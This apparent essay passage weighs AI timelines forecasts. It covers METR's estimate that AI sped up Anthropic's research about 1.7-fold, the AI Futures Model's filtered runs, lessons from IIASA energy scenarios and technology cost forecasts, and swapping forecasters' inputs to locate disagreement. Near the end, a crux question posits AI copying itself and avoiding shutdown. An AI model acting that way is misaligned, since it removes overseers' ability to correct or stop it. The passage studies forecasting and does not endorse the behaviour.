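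METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help accounted for perhaps 80% of it, and called this guess substantially uncertain. From the two figures, Lifland and colleagues derived an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same result, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. The same formula shows how much the answer depends on both figures:

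| Overall pace | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.4x |
| 2 times | 1.4x | 1.7x | 2.0x |
| 3 times | 1.7x | 2.4x | 3.0x |

Even the most aggressive version of the August model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to 1.7x or more. On this measure, the world was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although three months earlier the authors had graded it as slower than the scenario.

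The first row of the table matters because METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. With a pace of 1.4 and AI's share at 80%, the AI-driven part would be 1.3x. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, so that result would not be very surprising.

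If the twofold figure is right, individual researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses the figure to estimate how much research labour must have increased. If computation keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. At the rates in METR's simpler model, 2.6-fold a year for computation and fivefold for algorithms, algorithmic progress has to become 2.6 times as fast. Cotra then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so research labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or 6.7 times. Her own range at this step is 4 to 9. She raises the estimate to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

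Squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure. If the overall pace is 1.4 instead of 2, the 6.7 falls to 2.7. But if Cotra is roughly right, Kokotajlo's August estimate of 2 for coding uplift was much too low, and the staff surveys he had adjusted downward were closer to the truth.

METR's result also casts doubt on the December 2025 correction, because AI's effect on research before full automation has turned out much larger than the corrected model predicted. The correction removed real errors and made the model more coherent, but it apparently made this part of the forecast worse.

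### Keeping the simulations that match

A simple way to update a Monte Carlo simulation on a new measurement is to keep only the runs that match it. Each run of the AI Futures Model draws its own parameters and produces a history of how much AI speeds up research. Lifland and colleagues kept the runs that matched 1.7x in November 2026 and checked when those runs reached a Superhuman AI Researcher. This is Bayes' rule in its simplest form, because parameter combinations that make the evidence more likely leave more matching runs.

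They compared the result with several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, runs matching 1.7x | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Growth in staff-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
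| A toy model by Davidson | 2027 |

The runs that also matched an acceleration of 1.2x in May gave later dates. Going from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November means that the part above 1 doubled every 3.3 months. Acceleration was growing even faster in most of the runs that matched only the November figure.

Most of the methods rely on data from a single company, and two of them rely on what its staff say about themselves, so the broad agreement among the dates is weaker evidence than it looks. The simple extrapolations of Anthropic's figures don't allow for further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research, which is one reason the filtered model gives an earlier date.

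Filtering works best when many runs remain, but fewer than 400 of every 10,000 runs in Kokotajlo's version reached 1.7x, and even fewer did in the other versions. The February date therefore depends on the far ends of the authors' ranges, the parts they had the least reason to think about carefully when choosing the ranges.

A filter set at 1.7x also treats the measurement as accurate, although METR said it would not be surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Suppose the model's forecast for November centred on 1.25x, with a 4% chance of more than 1.7x, and the measurement is typically off by about a quarter. Someone who trusted both would estimate the true acceleration at about 1.4x.

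But the surprise is also a reason to trust the model less. Suppose a forecaster had been 80% sure that the model was basically sound, and thought that if it wasn't, the chance of seeing 1.7x was 30%. After the measurement, the probability that the model is sound falls to about 35%:

0.8 × 0.04 ÷ (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.35

Such a forecaster should accept something close to 1.7x, but then also be wary of the February date, since it comes from the same model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong, considering changes to both parameters and equations, but say they could not reach strong conclusions.

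The surviving runs also predict things other than the date, which gives another way to check them. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. METR tested something close to this in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers. The researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

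Brendan Halstead, one of the model's authors, had cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in August that put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste. But the tasks behind those results had checkable answers, and choosing a research direction usually doesn't. A few tasks can't settle how good AI's research taste is, but METR's results suggest that the surviving runs set it too high, and therefore that February 2027 is too early.

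### Replies to the November forecast

Readers can't examine most of the evidence behind these dates. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its conclusions, but it says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine them. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the unredacted version, points out that the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI were redacted. The 1.7x figure therefore combines a measurement with a judgement that outsiders can't check.

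Trends can speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Those models first appeared in 2024, inside METR's baseline period, so they don't by themselves explain a change after October 2025. But they show that a new training method can raise the pace, and METR thinks such other causes probably contributed in late 2025.

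With unreleased models included, it is hard to maintain that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace, although the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue this. He accepts METR's conclusion but thinks people should have seen it coming, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. METR takes a similar view of the timing in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which describes it as plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mid-July was a month before the AI Futures Project published its August forecast, so some of the surprise came from information that the forecasters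 lacked or discounted.

Even so, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he worries that some people are overreacting, since small changes in an accelerating trend dramatically change the date. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, responding to METR's new tasks, was not surprised that AI does worse on open-ended work and said that researchers need to study it much more. Most of the evidence for the acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers, so the date depends heavily on whether progress on them carries over to the rest of research.

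### Surprise before the deadline

The model Kokotajlo published in August gave a probability for an acceleration of 1.7x that November. His forecast therefore failed a test more than two years before its deadline, and everyone could see by how much. If he had published only a date, METR's report could not have contradicted it, because "even odds before 2029" is compatible with almost any level of acceleration in 2026. He could have moved the date by a month or by two years, and no one could have said which was right.

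The equations also limited how he and his colleagues could respond. If they accepted 1.7x, they could keep the same date only by changing something else in the model, such as how quickly AI's research taste improves, and others could then dispute that change. They still had a good deal of freedom, since they decided which extrapolations to add, whether to require the May figure, and how far to trust each result.

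The filtered model gives even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. If AI still can't design a useful evaluation by then, the forecasters will have to explain why its research taste fell so far short of what the runs they kept had predicted.

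## Comparing formal models with expert judgement

The AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance to something that then apparently happened, but its authors might have done no better without it. Nobody recorded what they would have predicted from intuition alone. Testing whether models are more accurate than experts requires forecasts of the same outcome from both, made on the same date and checked against what happened. The dates must match because a model fitted in 2018 has three more years of data than an expert who answered in 2015. The comparison should also include a simple trend. If a 33-parameter model is more accurate than the experts but less accurate than a line drawn through past data, the extra parameters made the forecast worse.

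The AI milestones are still ahead, so most of the evidence comes from energy and technology forecasts that are old enough to check.

### The world energy scenarios of 1981

The closest precedent for the charge against AI timelines models is a dispute about a study by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). The study involved more than 140 scientists, took seven years and cost about $6.5 million. *Energy in a Finite World*, the 1981 report on the study, set out a High and a Low scenario for world energy use up to 2030. According to the report, the scenarios came from three linked computer models: one for energy demand, one that found the cheapest way to supply it, and one for the effects on the economy.

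Bill Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to work with its energy models and ended up testing whether they added anything to their inputs. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, Keepin (1983) took the demand figures as given and tried to reproduce the supply results with a pocket calculator. The inputs sorted oil into three cost categories and set a ceiling on how much each region could extract or import in each period. Keepin used the cheapest oil first, always at the ceiling, and moved to the next category when it ran out. For the region containing Western Europe and Japan, his curve matched the published one almost exactly. Coal and gas were even easier to reproduce, because the published results were just the ceilings plotted on a graph.

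The modellers had set those ceilings by judgement, and in their report they called some of the inputs "guesstimates". The models were also supposed to correct one another in a loop, but the link from the economic model back to energy demand existed only "in theory". In *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984), Keepin concluded that informally chosen inputs had effectively fixed several of the main results. He and the sociologist Brian Wynne argued the same in *Nature* that year.

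Where the supply model did choose between technologies, small cost differences could decide the result. Conventional nuclear reactors produced a unit of electricity for $136 until the cheap uranium ran out, and for $146 after that. Fast breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they use, produced it for $143. Once the cheap uranium was gone, breeders were 2% cheaper, so the model added them as fast as its limits allowed. In the Low scenario for Latin America, the modellers had classed 1.6% of the uranium as cheap. Keepin calculated that if they had classed 8.7% as cheap, the model would never have added a breeder.

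His most dramatic example was electricity in the United States and Canada. He raised the cost of nuclear power by 16% and the limit on coal by what he described as 7%, and nuclear power disappeared.

Wolf Häfele, who had led the study, and his colleague Hans-Holger Rogner replied in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (1984) that Keepin had misunderstood what the models were for. They wrote that they had used the models to keep a huge number of assumptions consistent across seven world regions, and had never meant to forecast. They said that a model that minimises cost always selects the cheapest option, and that its solution always looks obvious once somebody has found it. They added that the ceilings came from years of research on resources, ports and mines, and that Keepin could do his sums on a calculator only because others had already worked out the inputs. They considered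 the informal judgement between model runs "a virtue, not a vice".

They also put Keepin's changes into the supply model, which took about five minutes. The shares in the last row below follow from the amounts they report.

| Electricity in the US and Canada, 2030 | Coal | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Published Low scenario | 8% | 77% |
| Keepin's hand calculation | 85% | 0% |
| Häfele and Rogner's rerun | about 60% | about 25% |

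The difference came from the coal limit. Keepin had raised the fifty-year total by 7%, but eliminating nuclear power required a 2030 limit almost 40% above the original. Rerunning the model therefore exposed an inconsistency that a careful critic had missed by hand, which is the use its developers had claimed for it. But the rerun also supports Keepin's main complaint. A 16% change in one cost, with slightly more coal, cut nuclear power by two thirds and breeders by almost 90%, and nobody in 1981 knew the costs of 2030 to within 16%.

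I think Keepin was right that the scenarios deserved less authority than the study's leaders gave them. Checking that assumptions fit together is useful, but it is not evidence that they are true, and the leaders still drew "robust" conclusions from these assumptions. One conclusion implied building a nuclear plant every few days for fifty years.

### How the scenarios turned out

Leo Schrattenholzer, a member of the original team, compared the scenarios with events a decade later in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* (1993). He found that the Low scenario had followed world energy use well up to 1990. It has also held up well since then. Its figure for 2020 was equivalent to 13.4 billion tonnes of oil, while BP's statistics put actual use at about 13.3 billion tonnes that year and about 13.9 billion in 2019, before the pandemic.

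Extrapolating a simple trend would have worked very badly. Final consumers' energy use worldwide had grown by 4.3% a year from 1950 to 1975, and continued growth at that rate would have given about three times the Low scenario's figure for 2020. The modellers instead made separate judgements about population, economic growth, lifestyles and efficiency, and added up the energy demand these implied. Their demand projection is probably the episode's best result for judgement combined with a model. Keepin's test didn't assess it, because he took demand as given.

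Some of the success was luck, though. In the scenario, the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe used 3 billion tonnes in 2020, more than twice their actual use, and this shortfall offset faster-than-projected growth in Asia. The designers had also given only even odds that energy use would fall between the two scenarios, and it fell at the very bottom of that range.

The supply projections did much worse. By 1992, the Low scenario's figure for nuclear output in 2020 was at least three times the median forecast in an international poll of energy analysts. Schrattenholzer points out that the same study contained a warning sign. A much simpler model, which fitted S-shaped curves to each fuel's market share, showed that nuclear power was growing faster than any earlier energy source had. But this model was not clearly more reliable, because it also suggested that natural gas might supply more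 than half the world's energy at its peak, and gas supplies about a quarter today.

In his 1978 book *Forecasting*, William Ascher reviewed decades of American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology, and found that a forecast's core assumptions mattered much more to its accuracy than its method. A sophisticated method couldn't make up for outdated assumptions, which forecasters often kept long after the facts had changed. The IIASA study fits this finding well. The same team used the same set of models for demand and nuclear power, but was right about demand and badly wrong about nuclear power.

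*What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviews long-term forecasts of American energy use. Most of those from the 1970s were too high because forecasters didn't foresee how much more efficiently the economy would use energy after the oil shocks. They also systematically underestimated their uncertainty. No parameter in their models represented the change in efficiency, so they could not have discovered the risk by varying the parameters.

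### Fitted trends against experts

Models have a much better record of forecasting technology costs, but these models are very simple. Under Moore's law, in its general form, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies by fitting each law to the earlier data and forecasting the rest. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

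A fitted trend can also come with an error estimate that nobody had to guess. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it moves by an average amount each year plus a random shock. If the shocks are independent, the typical error of a forecast τ years ahead is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of past yearly changes used to fit the trend. The τ under the root comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The τ²/m comes from measuring the average change imperfectly, a mistake that the forecast repeats every year. With yearly shocks of about 10% and ten years of data, a forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.3 after five years, 1.6 after ten and 2.2 after twenty.

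Farmer and Lafond's full model lets one year's shock carry over into the next. They tested it on past data for 53 technologies, and the errors followed the predicted distribution well. The width of the forecast is therefore based on how wrong such forecasts have been before. Lifland had no such record to use when he widened his AI forecast to allow for unknown mistakes.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) is the fairest comparison of trend forecasts and expert forecasts so far. It took six energy technologies for which panels of experts had forecast costs, made trend forecasts using only the data available in various earlier years, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. Both methods were therefore forecasting the same costs, at most ten years ahead.

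The forecasts based on trends were more accurate than the experts' forecasts. Each forecast gave a range that should have contained the true cost 90% of the time, and the tr
ends' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an announcement of the results, adds that the trends' central estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. The central forecasts were still too high for five of the six, because costs fell faster than either past data or the experts had suggested.

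Meng and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that models usually beat experts. Six technologies are a small sample, and the same climate policies and growing markets affected most of them. If the errors for any two technologies have a correlation of 0.5, the six provide only about as much evidence as 1.7 independent cases.

Experts have also overestimated the future costs of other clean energy technologies. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that experts surveyed in 2020 expected wind power in 2050 to cost half of what experts surveyed five years earlier had predicted. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that a large collection of expert forecasts predicted battery packs for electric trucks would reach about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but packs reached that price in 2024.

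The alternative offered there, which extrapolates simple trends, also depends on judgement. Battery prices have fallen by 28% for each doubling of total production, and production has grown by 60% a year. The alternative combines these trends to forecast a price of $27 in 2050. But prices would fall from $100 to $27 after only four doublings, or about six years at that pace. The 2050 figure makes sense only if growth in production slows drastically, and the forecaster has to judge when that will happen. *The structure of technological learning* found that, for equipment that makes hydrogen, the forecast can change a lot even with a fixed learning rate, depending on whether factories are assumed to learn from one another across regions and designs.

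Agreement between two trend models is also weak evidence that they are right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when Moore's law makes a large error, Wright's law usually makes one of similar size in the same direction. This is expected because, if production grows at a steady rate, costs that fall steadily with each doubling of production also fall steadily each year.

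### When the model is more elaborate

Most models that governments use for energy policy resemble the IIASA models much more than Moore's law. They represent the whole energy system and economy, with many inputs set by judgement. Their forecasts for solar power were much less accurate than those from the simple trends.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) found that energy-economy models had consistently overestimated the cost of renewable energy and underestimated how fast it would spread. Across 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall from 2010 to 2020, the average was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implied a fall to 77% of the starting cost, but the cost actually fell to about 20%.

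Part of the reason is that modellers often set a minimum cost for a technology or a maximum speed at which it could spread. These seemingly prudent limits made the forecasts worse in the same way that Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress did. Way and colleagues instead used cost trends for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, with errors estimated from past forecasts.

Experts can still contribute when asked about something they know. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each unit has to be customised, rather than forecasting costs. Past data on similar technologies then provide the rate at which costs fall. In a test on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped actual costs by 83–100%. Very wide ranges would pass that test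 easily, so their width matters, but it is sensible to have experts judge the design and to take the rate from data. In most AI timelines models, by contrast, the authors directly choose the speed-up from AI research or the requirement for full automation.

Outside energy, the evidence is less clear. In a tournament where social scientists forecast social trends, teams that relied on data and simple methods did better than those that used complicated methods, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. But a crowd of researchers and volunteers beat every model at forecasting COVID-19 cases in Germany and Poland one to four weeks ahead, even though it was overconfident. People may do well in such cases because they notice news, such as a planned lockdown, that a model cannot use.

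### Reviews of old technology forecasts

Extrapolating a cost trend requires a long series of measurements, which aren't available for most forecasts about future inventions. In 2013 Shannon Fye and colleagues checked a large set of old technology forecasts and found that, of nine characteristics, only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. But expert forecasts had the highest share of predicted events that happened, so the researchers concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

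That would favour models for AI timelines, which are about timing. However, forecasters mostly use quantitative methods for technologies with good data and steady progress. Those technologies may be easier to forecast by any method, and only testing both approaches on the same questions could show whether the method made the difference.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) found that unaided experts can forecast well over long periods. They assessed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and judged their overall accuracy quite high, though it differed a lot between information technology and weapons with physical effects. Such results depend on how generously the assessors read a forecast and on how many of the predicted technologies already existed as prototypes.

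In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, searched for evidence about forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found little he could use. Old forecasts are plentiful, but most are too vague to score, give no probability, or concern questions whose difficulty nobody can now judge. A 90% success rate is weak evidence of skill if the forecasts were easy. Muehlhauser concluded that people know very little about how well long-range forecasting works, not that it is impossible.

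### Early AI dates and scored AI forecasts

Decades before Biological Anchors, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, forecast AI by estimating how many operations a brain performs per second and extending the trend in computing power. According to the AI Futures Project, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted in about 2000 that AI would arrive in the late 2020s. The project considers the method's record surprisingly good compared with what most people believed at the time.

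This argument has some merit. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of those polled said that computers would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Kurzweil's and Legg's predictions were much closer to current forecasts. But current forecasts could also be wrong, and it is too early to check the two men's predictions for the late 2020s.

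Only one of the early forecast dates can be checked, and it was wrong. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. If the price of computation halves every two years, a 30-year shift is equivalent to raising the computing requirement 33,000-fold. Because his method allowed a shift that large, the computing trend could not have determined the date, however reliable the trend was. With Moravec's first date included, the record is one clear miss and two forecasts that may come true.

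Surveys of AI researchers haven't been steady either. In a 2023 survey, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

Some forecasts about AI can now be checked against outcomes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, about developments in AI and other fields. When the institute checked the short-term forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the AI specialists 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, including this one, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the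 specialists 24.6%.

General forecasting skill evidently didn't make up for knowing less about AI on these questions, although the two groups were about equally accurate across the whole tournament. All four benchmarks depend on the same burst of progress, so anyone who expected fast progress would have done well on all of them. No formal model took part, so the results show that experts underestimated AI, but not that a model would have done better. The elaborate models have erred in both directions. Biological Anchors assumed far slower algorithmic progress than occurred, while the *AI 2027* scenario was too fast, with events by mid-2026 having moved at about three quarters of its pace.

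Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the year's longest time horizon comes closer to a fair test, because she recorded both the trend extrapolation and her own, higher estimate. By late November the longest time horizon was 27 hours, slightly above her median of 24, so her judgement was more accurate than the trend. This is a single case, and METR switched to harder tasks during the year, but forecasters could easily produce dozens of such comparisons.

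### The part of a timelines model that has a record

Time horizons resemble the cost data in the energy studies. METR's measurements have risen fairly steadily for several years, and forecasters can extend the trend and learn within months how wrong they were. Fitted trends have a good record, which is some reason to trust this part of a timelines model over a direct guess, at least for a few years ahead.

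The rest of the model has no such support, including the guess at the horizon that full coding automation requires. The toy model gives a rough idea of how much each part matters. Suppose that the number of doublings per year typically varies by one around its average and that METR has six years of data. Farmer and Lafond's formula then gives a typical error in the trend of about 1.5 doublings over the 22 months until October 2028. The forecaster's range for the required horizon corresponds to a typical error of 2.8 doublings, so the guess accounts for about three quarters of the combined variance.

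The larger models add more components, whose inputs are mostly their authors' own judgements. Elaborate energy models with similar inputs missed the fall in solar costs, while a simple extrapolation of past prices came much closer. Modellers could test whether the extra components improve accuracy by publishing their model's forecasts of next year's time horizons, coding uplift and revenue alongside a simple extrapolation of each, then comparing both with the actual figures.

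## Using a model to find where forecasters disagree

Two people who disagree about a forecast can use a model to work out why, long before anyone can check the date it predicts. Each enters their own values into the same equations. They then swap one input at a time and see how much of the gap between their dates each swap closes. If one predicts 2028 and the other 2032, they may find that they disagree mostly about how fast time horizons double, which METR measures.

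### Two forecasters and the toy model

Suppose Ana expects time horizons to double every 3.6 months and thinks full coding automation requires a horizon of one working year. Ben expects them to double every 7 months and thinks automation requires a horizon of ten working years. Both agree that the present horizon is 27 hours.

| Doubling time | Horizon required | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | Ana's | 22 months | October 2028 |
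| Ben's | Ana's | 43 months | July 2030 |
| Ana's | Ben's | 34 months | October 2029 |
| Ben's | Ben's | 67 months | June 2032 |

Ana's and Ben's dates are 44 months apart. If Ana adopts Ben's doubling time first, her date moves by 21 months, and adopting his requirement then moves it by another 23. If she adopts the requirement first, her date moves by 12 months, and the doubling time then moves it by another 32. The order matters because Ben's requirement adds 3.3 doublings, and each takes longer at his pace than at hers. About 11 months of the gap appear only when she adopts both inputs.

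Averaging over both orders attributes 60% of the gap to the doubling time and 40% to the requirement. A model with eight inputs has 40,320 orders, so it is quicker to swap each input alone, once starting from Ana's settings and once from Ben's. If an input hardly moves the date either time, it is probably not what they disagree about.

A sensitivity analysis would rank the inputs differently, because it measures how uncertain each one is. The present horizon could be badly wrong, but it explains none of this gap because Ana and Ben use the same figure. It is also worth swapping inputs between forecasters who agree on a date, since differences in their inputs may cancel out.

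### Cotra's model with the tournament's numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters. Some of its questions resembled inputs to Cotra's Biological Anchors model, and Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into that model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The last column below shows how much each difference between their answers and Cotra's inputs would change the computation a developer can afford in 2050, ignoring Cotra's limits on spending and algorithms.

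| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Effect by 2050 of using their figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar at the start | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) | 5 times less |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 15 times less |
| Largest training run at the start | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | 29 times less |
| Spending on it doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 130 times less |
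| Algorithms halve the computation needed every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 9 to 360 times more |

With the superforecasters' figures, the chance that enough computation is affordable by 2050 falls from about 46% to 20%, and the median moves from 2050 to around 2090. Even the most aggressive version of their forecasts gives a median of 2065. Spending growth makes the biggest difference, but the price trend also matters a great deal because its effect keeps growing over the longer wait. Faster algorithmic progress does little to offset them because, for the medium-horizon anchor, algorithms reach Cotra's ceiling by about 2040 anyway.

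Some of these gaps exist because the forecasts covered different things, not because the forecasters disagreed. Tournament forecasters estimated the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts big companies get, which cut the price by a factor of two to three. Hadshar thinks this explains most of the difference in the starting price, but it leaves a factor of about two to three unexplained. The tournament's question about algorithms covered image recognition up to 2030, while Cotra was forecasting progress on transformative AI, which she expected to be slower than progress on such narrow tasks.

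The comparison found a real disagreement about spending that people could check within a few years. The superforecasters' doubling time of 8.4 years means that they expected the largest training run of 2050 to cost only about $300 million. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run so far was already higher than the superforecasters' figure for 2024. Cotra's $1 billion for 2025 was still more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate, so she could also have been wrong.

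*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* repeats the exercise with a model from Epoch AI that estimates the computation required from scaling laws, the measured relationships between an AI model's size, data and performance. Epoch AI's default inputs give a median of 2036. Growth in spending again makes the most difference.

Neither comparison covers the most important disagreement, which is how much computation transformative AI would require with the methods of 2020. Cotra spent most of her effort on this input, but the tournament had no question about it. Kokotajlo has pointed out that changing only this input in Cotra's model to what he considers reasonable gives a median of around 2030. Someone who thinks the requirement is low can accept the superforecasters' price forecasts and still expect transformative AI soon.

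The superforecasters also didn't believe the model's output. With their own figures, the model gives a 35% chance of enough computation by 2070, but in a survey at the end of the tournament their median for transformative AI by then was 3.75%. Part of the difference comes from the survey's strict definition, a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. They gave artificial general intelligence by 2070 a 13% chance, still far below 35%.

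For 2100, the model gives 78% with Cotra's inputs and 60% with the superforecasters' inputs, while the superforecasters themselves gave 3% to such a year of growth. Replacing the inputs therefore closed 18 of the 75 percentage points between Cotra's model and the superforecasters' stated view, or about a quarter. The rest depends on the computation required, obstacles the model leaves out, or the definition.

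The model can at least show what the superforecasters would have to believe. If they accepted its structure and attributed the whole difference for 2070 to the computation requirement, that requirement would have to be a few million times higher than Cotra estimates, with a median near her evolution anchor. This calculation assumes that her distribution is roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A superforecaster who finds such a high requirement too extreme would have to name an obstacle other than computation or raise the 3.75% forecast.

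### When the forecasters share a model

Lifland and Kokotajlo publish separate settings for the AI Futures Model, so readers can see which differences explain their dates. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about two and a half years later than Kokotajlo's. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland used his judgement to add about a year and a half to his model's median, while Kokotajlo left his unchanged. Using the same inputs would therefore have closed only about one year of the gap.

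In April 2026, Kokotajlo used a doubling time of 4 months and a requirement of one working year, and Lifland used 4.5 months and 125 working years. The toy model, starting from an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, shows roughly how much each difference matters:

| | Gap between their dates | Closed by swapping the requirement | Closed by swapping the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 36 months | 28–31 months | 5–8 months |
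| Each doubling 10% shorter | 12 months | 7–8 months | 3–4 months |

The ranges show the effect of the order. The requirement explains most of the gap in either order, but its effect is much smaller if growth accelerates, so the importance of the disagreement over the requirement also depends on whether growth is superexponential.

Nobody can measure the required horizon in advance, which is partly why the AI Futures Project added other methods in August. It now gives most weight to coding uplift, partly because an Automated Coder's uplift is much less uncertain than its time horizon. When a swap shows that a dispute depends on a number nobody can measure, rebuilding that part of the model is often more productive than arguing about the number.

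In the project's takeoff settings, Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree about how fast AI's research taste improves, though evidence has narrowed the difference. Lifland raised his estimate from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing early results from P-Zero Research, while Kokotajlo left his at 3 because it was already higher. They both put the gap between a top researcher's taste and a typical one's at about 4, so swapping those estimates would change very little.

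Published settings can also understate how much forecasters disagree. For example, Kokotajlo's date in the simple uplift model is six months later because he partly deferred to colleagues on the doubling time. Forecasters who want to find where they disagree should enter the values they would use on their own, and defer to one another afterwards.

Because Lifland and colleagues share a model, a single measurement can change all their forecasts. After METR's report on Anthropic, they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. But people who share equations, colleagues and evidence agree more easily with each other than with outsiders.

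### Eight weeks of argument

The best evidence against expecting much from this approach comes from a study whose participants did not share a model. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation) by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

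Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main task was to find cruxes, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their views on catastrophe as much as possible.

| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
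|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned participants' estimates moved only slightly, and not all of that movement was due to the discussion. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. Several questions together might narrow it more, but the researchers didn't measure how the answers were correlated, so nobody can simply add up the effects.

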